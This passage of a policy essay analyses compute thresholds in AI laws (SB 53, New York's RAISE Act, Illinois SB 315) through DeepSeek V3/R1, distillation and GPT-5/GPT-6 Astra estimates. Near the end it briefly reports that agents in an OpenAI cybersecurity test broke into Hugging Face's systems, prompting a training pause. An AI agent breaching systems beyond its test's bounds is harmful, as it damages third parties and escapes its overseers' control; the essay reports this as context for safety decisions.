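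The law's civil penalties, which go up to a million dollars per violation, also apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with 50 million dollars in revenue could train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, fail to report a serious incident and owe no such penalty. This is strange for a law about catastrophic risk, since a developer's low revenue doesn't make its model safer. A firm that can pay for 5 × 10^26 operations can also afford to write a report, so the usual defence that small firms can't afford compliance doesn't hold here.

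The test was originally broader. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), amendments made to satisfy opponents raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute line. The same amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered.

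SB 53 therefore has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate a model below the compute threshold. The legislature's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require additional legislation.

### The annual review

In place of the Attorney General's power, SB 53 has a yearly review by the California Department of Technology, the state's IT agency. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the department must recommend whether and how to update three definitions. "Frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" should cover developers at the frontier themselves, and "large frontier developer" should cover well-resourced frontier developers.

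The department has to consider five things:

- thresholds in international standards and federal rules, adopting a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or deployment that they will be covered
- how simple it is to work out who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

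Compute does better than capability tests on the criteria of early answers and outside verification, for the practical reasons Heim and Koessler gave. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their compute totals or report them to the state. A developer that believes its model is just under 10^26 doesn't have to file anything, so outsiders can check its claim only if someone volunteers the data. In the EU, a provider above the threshold must at least send the Commission its compute estimate. Requiring the same in California would improve verification more than changing the threshold would.

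The department's standard, "at the frontier", is relative, like "most advanced" in the EU's Act, so its review is likely to push the threshold up as training runs grow. The department also isn't asked to find models behind the frontier, though the legislature was worried about them.

The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until the end of May 2026. As of early August, almost five months before the deadline, a state register, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed. Whatever the department recommends, the threshold won't change unless the legislature passes a new law, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out. Biden's order had set the same threshold but let a cabinet secretary replace it.

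### New York and Illinois

New York first tried a different approach. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as originally signed, applied to developers that had spent more than 100 million dollars in total on compute for frontier models. According to the legal news site JD Supra, it also covered models distilled from a larger one if the compute cost more than 5 million dollars. This distillation rule directly addressed the problem that a student model's compute total leaves out its teacher's training. At the two price estimates used above, 5 million dollars buys between 3 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24 operations, far below 10^26.

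Amendments signed in March 2026 removed both tests. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also copies California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, and so counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The changes make compliance easier for companies that operate in both states, but New York lost the only provision in these laws aimed at small, highly capable models.

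New York's act still differs from California's in some ways. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Companies that only build products on other firms' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Starting in 2028, a state office will report every year and may recommend changes to the act, but it has no list of criteria to follow like California's.

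Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It uses the same compute line and the same 500-million-dollar revenue threshold, but adds a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028.

Its definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model using computing power that meets the definition's specifications. It omits California's words about what the person "has used, or intends to use". In the Llama example, this omission makes it easier to argue that the second company is covered, because the specifications include the original training run. It also makes the status of an unfinished run less clear. An amendment on the Illinois General Assembly's website explicitly covered outsiders who modify a frontier model, if they meet the definition for the modified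 version, but the final definition doesn't contain that sentence.

| Measure | Compute line | Money test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047 (June 2024 version) | 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune a covered model | Training cost above $100 million, except for fine-tuned models | Vetoed September 2024 |
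| SB 53, California | 10^26, including later modifications | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | Signed September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect January 2027 |

### Federal law

No federal definition had replaced these definitions by July 2026, when *Big tech, meet big oversight* (2026), by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, described federal action on AI regulation as absent. President Trump had signed an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws shortly before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and Illinois passed its law anyway.

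Congress could override the states, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it. A federal definition could also change California's threshold without preempting state law, because the Department of Technology would have to recommend adopting that definition wherever doing so was consistent with SB 53's purposes.

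## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: the same capability from less training compute

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model that matched or beat models above the European line on many tests. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives both numbers that the parameter formula needs. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

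6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

The chip-hours are consistent with this total. Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. To perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, each chip had to average 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second. This is 35 per cent of the chip's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. For those, Epoch AI assumes a peak of 1.5 × 10^15 operations a second, which gives a utilisation of about 23 per cent. That is on the low side, but even at 50 per cent the total would be 7.2 × 10^24, so V3 was below 10^25 on any reasonable assumption about utilisation.

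After pre-training, DeepSeek trained the model to handle longer passages. Based on the report's batch sizes, this stage used less than 1 per cent as many tokens as pre-training but 4.5 per cent as many chip-hours. The computation for attention, which the formula leaves out, probably explains much of the difference.

### Against a model above the line

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 11.5 times as many as training V3. DeepSeek ran the same in-house tests on the pre-trained versions of both models.

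| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 52.8 | 64.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| NaturalQuestions (factual recall) | 41.5 | 40.0 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 56.8 | 51.3 |
| Pile (error in predicting text, lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.548 |

Heim and Koessler rely on compute predicting loss and loss predicting capability, and the second step is the weak one here. The last row shows that Llama's extra compute gave it a slightly lower loss, much as scaling laws predict. But Llama was still more than ten points behind in mathematics and programming, the kinds of skill that regulators tend to worry about.

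The chat version of V3 was also competitive with the leading closed models of the time. It scored 90.2% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, against 74.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It trailed Claude at fixing real software bugs (42.0% to 50.8%) and GPT-4o at answering short factual questions (24.9% to 38.2%). Neither company has published its model's training compute, so the comparison with Llama is more reliable.

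DeepSeek ran these tests itself. The chat scores slightly overstate what 3.3 × 10^24 operations achieved, because V3's post-training also used worked solutions from an early version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. When DeepSeek trained an older model on such solutions, the model's score on the same mathematics problems rose from 74.6 to 83.2. The scores in the table are from before post-training, so this doesn't affect them.

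### Where the savings came from

V3's largest saving came from its sparse design. Most of its 61 layers contain 256 small blocks of weights, called experts, plus one that every token uses. For each token, the model scores the 256 experts and uses the eight with the highest scores. If V3 had used all 671 billion of its weights for every token, the same training run would have taken 6 × 10^25 operations. This comparison overstates the saving, since such a dense model would presumably have been better than V3.

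Sparse models are hard to train because they tend to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others learn little. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but the penalty interferes with learning to predict text. DeepSeek instead adjusts each expert's routing score slightly after every training step, down if the expert was overloaded and up if it was underused. In a trial on a model with 229 billion weights, this raised the HumanEval score from 40.2 to 46.3. In another trial at the same scale, training the model to predict two tokens ahead instead of one raised the score from 44.5 to 53.7, while the loss barely changed. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a nine-point gain is about 15 more problems solved, some of which could be due to chance.

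V3 cost less to train because it needed fewer operations. DeepSeek also used 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster and needs less memory but doesn't reduce the number of operations. Even with this faster arithmetic, DeepSeek got no more out of each chip-hour than Meta did. Dividing each model's training operations by its chip-hours gives about 1.2 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour for both. The faster arithmetic seems only to have made up for losses elsewhere, such as the extra communication between chips that a sparse model needs.

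DeepSeek also changed the training data, increasing the share of mathematics and code and reducing repetition. It published no experiment that isolates the effect of these changes, so outsiders can't tell how much of V3's lead over Llama in those subjects comes from better methods and how much from training more on them.

Llama 405B may also have been unusually inefficient, which would exaggerate V3's saving. Epoch AI compares V3 with the smaller Llama 3 70B, which used only about twice V3's compute and still did much worse, and attributes the difference to V3's newer architecture. The Chinese model Qwen2.5 72B, trained on 18 trillion tokens, used 7.8 × 10^24 operations by the formula, and V3 beat it on most tests with less than half of that. DeepSeek's saving is probably better described as two to three times over good contemporary models than as 11.5 times.

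### What reinforcement learning added

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers started from V3's pre-trained weights and first built a trial model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, mostly in mathematics, programming and science. A program checked the final answers or ran the code, and training made the better answers in each group more likely. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. R1 itself went through further rounds of reinforcement learning and training on examples, partly to make its reasoning readable.

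DeepSeek's cost table for this work lists 101,000 H800-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating training examples and 41,000 for R1, or 147,000 in total. At 2 dollars an hour, that is 294,000 dollars. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 5 to 20 per cent utilisation in reinforcement learning. Utilisation is low because the model spends much of its time writing answers, which uses the chips less efficiently than ordinary training. On that assumption, the 147,000 hours amount to 2.6 × 10^22 to 1.0 × 10^23 operations, or about 1 to 3 per cent of V3's pre-training.

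The number and maximum length of R1-Zero's answers give another estimate of its training compute. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers, with a maximum length of 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. If every answer had reached the maximum, the total would be 2.1 × 10^11 tokens. At two operations per active weight to generate a token and six to train on it, the ceiling is 6.3 × 10^22 operations, leaving out attention and some smaller items. The same conversion from chip-hours gives between 1.8 × 10^22 and 7.2 × 10^22 for R1-Zero, so the two methods agree well.

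These figures conflict with the estimate by Erben and colleagues that post-training R1 took a quarter as much compute as the training before it. A quarter of V3's total is 8.2 × 10^23 operations, but DeepSeek's 147,000 chip-hours would have produced only 5.2 × 10^23 even at full 16-bit speed. Unless the cost table omits a great deal of work, their estimate is at least eight times too high.

The correction makes the problem for thresholds worse. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, compared with 39.2 for V3, and beat 96 per cent of human entrants in programming contests, compared with 59 per cent for V3. The training behind these gains used a tenth or less of the compute that the European one-third rule would allow an outside company. It would also fit easily within the 20 per cent that Erben and colleagues would exempt from detailed tracking.

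There are limits to how far this result generalises. R1 improved much less at fixing real software bugs, from 42.0 to 49.2, because DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. R1 also writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, so part of the gain comes from using more compute per answer. The method also needed a strong starting model. Guo and colleagues tried it early on with models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME. That supports counting pre-training compute, since a developer without a capable base model gains little from the low-compute reinforcement learning step.

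DeepSeek's totals leave out earlier research and trial runs, though public discussion often treats such figures as the full price of a model. The European count also excludes experiments, so the omission matters much more for estimating what V3 and R1 cost DeepSeek than for determining where they fall relative to the European threshold.

### Whose compute a distilled model carries

DeepSeek then used R1 to help train six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. It trained them on about 800,000 worked answers, most of them reasoning written by a version of R1. The answers average 5,355 tokens, so the whole set has about 4.3 billion. Training a 32-billion-weight model on three passes through the set takes about 2.5 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of what the model's pre-training took.

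The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME, almost as high as R1. Guo and colleagues also trained the same base model without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored only 47.0 per cent. Copying R1's reasoning produced a much better result with far less compute.

A regulator could count the compute of this student model, or of the larger 70-billion-parameter one, in several ways. The table uses Qwen2.5's 18 trillion training tokens for the smaller student, Epoch AI's comparison with V3 for the larger one, and 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1.

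| What the count includes | 32-billion student (Qwen) | 70-billion student (Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on R1's answers only | 2.5 × 10^21 | 5.4 × 10^21 |
| Adding the student's earlier training | 3.5 × 10^24 | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| Adding R1's training as well | 6.9 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |

The larger student is right at the European threshold if R1's training compute is included. The Commission's guidelines don't count a teacher's training, so under them the student is well below the threshold. DeepSeek also wouldn't become the provider of the modified model under the one-third rule, because it added less than a thousandth of the original model's compute.

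Leaving out the teacher's compute understates what went into the student, as the failed attempt to reach 72.6 without a teacher shows. But adding all of the teacher's compute to every student's total can overstate it. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, beat GPT-4o on mathematics (83.9 to 74.6) but scored far lower on graduate-level science questions (33.8 to 49.9) and programming (16.9 to 32.9). Adding 3.4 × 10^24 operations to its total would rank it with V3, even though it had learned only a narrow part of what R1 could do. No fixed share of the teacher's compute would be right for both students, because what carries over depends on the examples and on how much the student can learn from them.

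The chain may also go back further than R1. DeepSeek reports that it did not deliberately put synthetic data into V3's pre-training, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on their models' outputs. As evidence that its method works without such help, DeepSeek points to a 7-billion-weight mathematics model from August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. A model built on it with reinforcement learning scored 22.3 per cent on the AIME, against 7.9 per cent for the ordinary version. This is decent evidence, but it can't show how much R1 gained from other models' outputs.

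Regulators cannot currently settle such disputes. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own compute figures and have had no independent technical way to check whether someone has used distillation to stay below a threshold.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

V3 is only one model, so it can't establish how quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date. That depends on how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls across models, and published estimates of that rate differ enormously.

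*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 by their error in predicting standard texts, and found that the compute needed for a given error fell about threefold a year. In December 2025, Ho and others published a new estimate based on benchmarks, with models that took different tests placed on a single scale of ability. The new rate was about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no gain) to 50. In the same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, estimated that once a model has reached a given ability, the compute other developers need to match it falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

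The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Estimates based on text-prediction error miss much of what developers gain from better-chosen data and post-training, as the comparison between V3 and Llama shows. Estimates based on benchmark scores include those gains, along with any effort to do well on the benchmarks themselves. Catch-up estimates also include what followers can gain by copying published methods and training on the leaders' outputs, and the compute used for the leaders' models isn't counted in the followers' totals.

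Catch-up estimates also depend on which models are compared. V3 matched Llama 405B with 11.5 times less compute five months after Llama's release, which implies an efficiency gain of about 350 times a year. That is not a believable rate of progress, because it mostly reflects how inefficient Llama was. A comparison that starts from the first model to reach some ability will often start from an inefficient one.

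If a capability takes 10^25 training operations today and that number falls by a factor of r each year, the capability will take 10^25 / r^t operations after t years.

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | Time until it takes 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 1.7 years |
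| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 1.1 years |

The last column uses the European Commission's rule of thumb for whether a model is general-purpose. At MIRI's lower rate, it would take under two years before a model as capable as one just above the systemic-risk threshold could be trained with less compute than the general-purpose threshold.

These rates may not hold for that long, and they may differ between small and large runs or between designs. Still, after two years the rows for 3 and 16 times a year differ by a factor of 28, while the two ways of counting a model's operations differ by about 1.4 on average. Regulators have put a lot of work into how to count operations, but whether the threshold still means anything depends on how fast efficiency improves.

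The catch-up rate, despite its flaws, is the relevant one for a law aimed at dangerous abilities, because it doesn't matter to the public whether a developer got below the compute threshold with a better architecture or by copying a stronger model's answers. The slower rates better predict what the leading developers will do with their next large run, since a leader has no stronger model to copy.

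### Why the leaders may stay ahead

The case for lowering the threshold every year to match the drift is complicated, as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains. Better methods have an access effect, in which more developers can afford any given capability, and a performance effect, in which every developer gets more from the compute it already has.

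Suppose a leading company can use 10^26 operations to train a model and a start-up can use 10^24. Then better methods cut the compute needed for any given capability to a sixth. The start-up can now build a model that used to take 6 × 10^24 operations, which is more capable than any it could build before. The leader can build one that would have taken 6 × 10^26, which nobody has built yet. The leader still has a hundredfold advantage, and the gap grows if it also spends its larger revenues on bigger training runs.

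On this argument, the largest developers will usually be the first to reach a new dangerous capability, so strict duties for them also give everyone else warning of what smaller developers will be able to do in a year or two. A threshold that rises with the largest runs would serve that purpose but would do nothing about the start-up. Pilz, Heim and Brown accept this limitation and want governments to use the lead time to prepare defences and, in some cases, to slow the spread of particular capabilities.

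Heim and Koessler give another reason to raise a threshold over time. As training gets cheaper, more small developers can afford a run above any fixed threshold, and the resulting duties are a heavier burden on them than on large developers.

Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument depends on leaders keeping their advantage where it matters, and there are two reasons to doubt this. A capability that is good enough for an attack stays good enough however far ahead the leaders move, so a constant hundredfold gap doesn't protect against the attack unless the leaders' better models also help with defence. And a developer that releases its weights, as DeepSeek did for both V3 and R1, lets others have the capability without having to train a model.

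### The open-weight lag

How much warning the leading models provide depends on how far behind the open-weight models are. R1 was not far behind, as DeepSeek released it about four months after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. R1 equalled the December version of o1 on the 2024 AIME (79.8 per cent to 79.2). It scored slightly lower on the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's training (75 per cent to 80). It also scored lower on graduate-level science (71.5 to 75.7) and much lower on factual questions (30.1 to 47.0). A week after its release, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on the style-adjusted ranking of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers.

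General progress in methods can't explain much over four months. At a sixfold yearly gain, it cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of only 1.8. If a developer matches a leading model that quickly with many times less compute, the likely explanation is that it relied on copying or distillation, or that the leading model's training run was wasteful. OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute, so nobody can make this comparison for R1.

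Open-weight models will not necessarily stay below 10^25. By the parameter formula, a model reaches 10^25 when its active weights multiplied by its training tokens equal 1.7 × 10^24. With V3's 37 billion active weights, that takes 45 trillion tokens, about three times V3's dataset. With 50 billion it takes 33 trillion, and with 100 billion only 17 trillion. The same calculation applies to the leading open-weight models of 2026, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, whatever their total size. A successor with twice V3's active weights and twice its data would reach 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold but still far below the American one.

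## GPT-5: a leading model that was not the largest training run

If the largest training runs are the first to produce dangerous abilities, a threshold that follows those runs gives everyone early warning. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is an awkward case for this idea. It was the leading model when it came out, yet OpenAI had probably used more training compute for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), notes that each earlier whole-number generation of GPT had taken about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

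### The evidence on the two models

OpenAI has not published the training compute for GPT-5 or GPT-4.5. There is fairly direct evidence that GPT-4.5 was very large. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for it, so the company trained it across several, aiming for a tenfold jump. OpenAI also charged 15 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and 10 times as much per output token. A model with more active weights costs more to run, so these prices suggest a large model, though they also depend on what customers will pay.

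The extra compute did improve GPT-4.5. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the newsletter writer tmychow compared the benchmark scores of eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, a period too short for methods to change much. GPT-4.5 matched or slightly beat the score that this trend predicts for a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. The test is rough because it uses Meta's models to judge OpenAI's, but it gives no sign that scaling had stopped working. GPT-4.5's problem was its competitors. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

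The case that GPT-5 used less compute is more indirect. Until 2024, most language models took about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then developers learned to train reasoning models such as R1 by reinforcement learning. Epoch AI argues that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and far cheaper because post-training used so little compute to begin with. In its example, a developer could spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, or use the new methods to get the same performance with $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving is an estimate based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

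OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. But reinforcement learning needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model. It also needs many good practice tasks, which take time to build. OpenAI was also under pressure to release a new model, because Anthropic was ahead in coding and people had expected GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result. This is plausible, but Epoch AI inferred it from OpenAI's circumstances, and says only that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more training compute than GPT-5.

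For a legal threshold, whether the better model is still above the line matters more than which of the two was larger. At the two prices used earlier, 70 million and 145 million dollars for 10^26 operations, the older recipe in Epoch AI's illustration takes 1.4 to 2.9 × 10^26 operations and the newer one 1.5 to 3.1 × 10^25. The compute needed for the same capability would fall from above the American threshold to below it, but stay above the European one. These figures are not estimates for either model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less than the roughly 500 million dollars that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, spent on training Grok 4.

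GPT-5 was also part of a wider pattern. According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year, or by a factor of 56 over the same period. Most of the leading models were therefore below the American threshold, unless GPT-4 took more than 3.3 × 10^25 operations.

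### How reinforcement learning uses compute

Reinforcement learning repeats the three steps that DeepSeek used for R1: the model writes attempts at a task, a program or a second model scores them, and the computer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Writing a token takes about two operations per active weight, and training on it takes about six. Running a program to check a final answer takes very little compute, but a second model that reads every attempt performs about two operations per token for each of its own active weights.

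Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion active weights on 10 trillion tokens. During reinforcement learning, the model generates 600 million attempts averaging 10,000 tokens each. A grading model of the same size reads every attempt, and the developer trains the first model on all of them.

| Step | Tokens | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 10 trillion | 6.0 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^24 |
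| Updating the weights | 6 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Writing the attempts | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.08 × 10^25 |
| Scoring the attempts | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.20 × 10^25 |

If only weight updates counted, this model would be just below the European threshold. Under the Commission's general rule, the developer must also count the compute used to write the model's attempts, including those it discards, which puts the model above the threshold. Erben and colleagues would count this compute too, because the attempts depend on the model's current state. The compute used to score the attempts should also count under the Commission's rule, because the scores determine what the model learns.

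California's SB 53 explicitly includes reinforcement learning but doesn't specify which of its steps count. The natural reading is that the compute used to write attempts counts, because reinforcement learning can't happen without them, but the law leaves that decision to the developer. If every figure in the example were ten times larger, that decision would also determine which side of the American threshold it fell on.

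Safety monitoring also uses compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that check what models do during training and use roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference they monitor. For the attempts in the example, that is about 2.4 × 10^23 operations. Monitoring doesn't make a model more capable, so under the Commission's rule it shouldn't count, but chip logs will include it if it runs on the same machines.

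Reinforcement learning is a larger problem for estimates based on chip logs, because it uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. In the example, each of the two stages takes 6 × 10^24 operations. If utilisation is 40 per cent in pre-training and 10 per cent in reinforcement learning, the second stage needs four times as many chip-hours. Applying the 40 per cent figure to all the chip-hours would give 3 × 10^25 operations, two and a half times the true total. The hardware method therefore needs separate records for each stage once reinforcement learning is a large part of training.

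That can happen quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 per cent of pre-training compute, it would match it in eight months. Tripling post-training compute adds 2 per cent to the total when it is that small, but doubles the total once the two stages are equal. Epoch AI therefore expected developers to be able to improve models with little extra compute for not much more than a year. After that, better models would again require larger runs, and GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI acknowledged that a shortage of good text or practice tasks might prevent this.

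### GPT-6 and the return to larger runs

The prediction appears to have been right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The evidence is OpenAI's own statement, and the number of chips alone doesn't establish how many operations the training used. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, repeated the chip figure in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* but wouldn't discuss the model's architecture.

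A rough total is possible with some borrowed assumptions. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the hardware as the company's Grace Blackwell systems, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes that 3.7 million chips of this kind perform 2 × 10^22 operations a second, or about 5.4 × 10^15 each. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the length of the run at 90 to 120 days, without giving a source. For 100,000 chips over that time:

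- at 30 per cent utilisation, the total is 1.3 to 1.7 × 10^27 operations
- at 5 per cent, the low end of what Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning, it is 2.1 to 2.8 × 10^26

If the chips used 16-bit numbers throughout, both ranges would be about half as large. Astra is above 10^26 in every case, provided the duration is roughly right.

Astra also led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. But Fable 5.1 led Astra in software engineering, 167 to 164. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Fable was trained with more or less compute than Astra, so the comparison can't show how much the size of the training run contributed to the scores.

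### Large runs and large companies

Grok 4 has the largest published training-compute estimate of any single model, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That figure follows from Epoch AI's description of a run of 5 × 10^28 operations as 100 times larger. Its predecessor, Grok 3, was the first model in Epoch's data with an estimate above 10^26. Yet no Grok model appears on Epoch's list of models that have set a record on its index. GPT-5 took the lead a month after Grok 4 came out and, if Epoch is right about GPT-4.5, used less training compute than either Grok 3 or Grok 4.

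So the largest run in a given year doesn't reliably produce the strongest model. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is another example. Epoch AI estimates that it used more than three times GPT-4's compute, but it didn't clearly beat the best models from other companies.

However, the companies that set records all have enormous computing resources. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that developing a leading model costs billions of dollars, and finds only five companies that have been able to spend that much. Three of the five, including Meta, have had little success from that spending. Money and chips therefore seem necessary for a leading general-purpose model but far from sufficient.

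OpenAI's spending fits this explanation. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's compute budget for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Most of its compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users, as Epoch AI reports in *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. GPT-5 may well have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even if its final run was smaller, because OpenAI needed so many experiments to make the new methods work.

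The European count excludes such experiments, so the total for a model that benefits from them omits much of the compute behind its developer's lead. A regulator looking for the companies with the most compute in 2025 would have found OpenAI, whichever of its models was best, but one looking for the largest training run would have found Grok 4.

Developers also keep putting their efficiency gains into larger runs. OpenAI seems to have used the efficiency of GPT-5's methods to make a much stronger model with a much larger run, as Erben and colleagues expected developers to do. Huang says 400,000 chips are planned for what follows Astra. If that continues, GPT-5 will look like an interruption of about a year in the growth of training runs, when better post-training was cheaper than a bigger run. The next method could cause a similar interruption, and a threshold set near the largest runs would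 miss the best models while it lasted.

### No compute figures for the models of 2026

No one seems to have published an estimate, in operations, of the training compute of any closed frontier model released in 2026. Outsiders have little information to work with. Even for Astra, whose developer announced the chip count, the result calculated above varies by a factor of about 16 depending on utilisation and number format. That range is enough to place Astra above the thresholds, but one as wide would not show whether a model near a threshold had crossed it.

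Extrapolating from the models it could measure, Epoch AI expected about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. The forecast covers only models that developers have announced and whose compute Epoch AI can estimate. If the leading companies publish nothing, nobody outside them can check whether the forecast came true.

Epoch AI has looked for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, even when their compute is unknown, by checking whether their benchmark scores are at least as high as those of weaker models known to be above that threshold. This method is sensible, but it selects candidates by capability, so the resulting list is poor evidence that compute predicts capability, which is the assumption behind the thresholds.

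The European Commission receives providers' own estimates of training compute, which California doesn't require. Outsiders, including anyone who comments on the state's annual review, have to rely on guesses or on what companies choose to announce when they test whether the 10^26 threshold still covers the strongest models.

### OpenAI's held training run

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show where a leading developer thought the danger was. In July, agents running one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run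 on hold while it studied smaller ones. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

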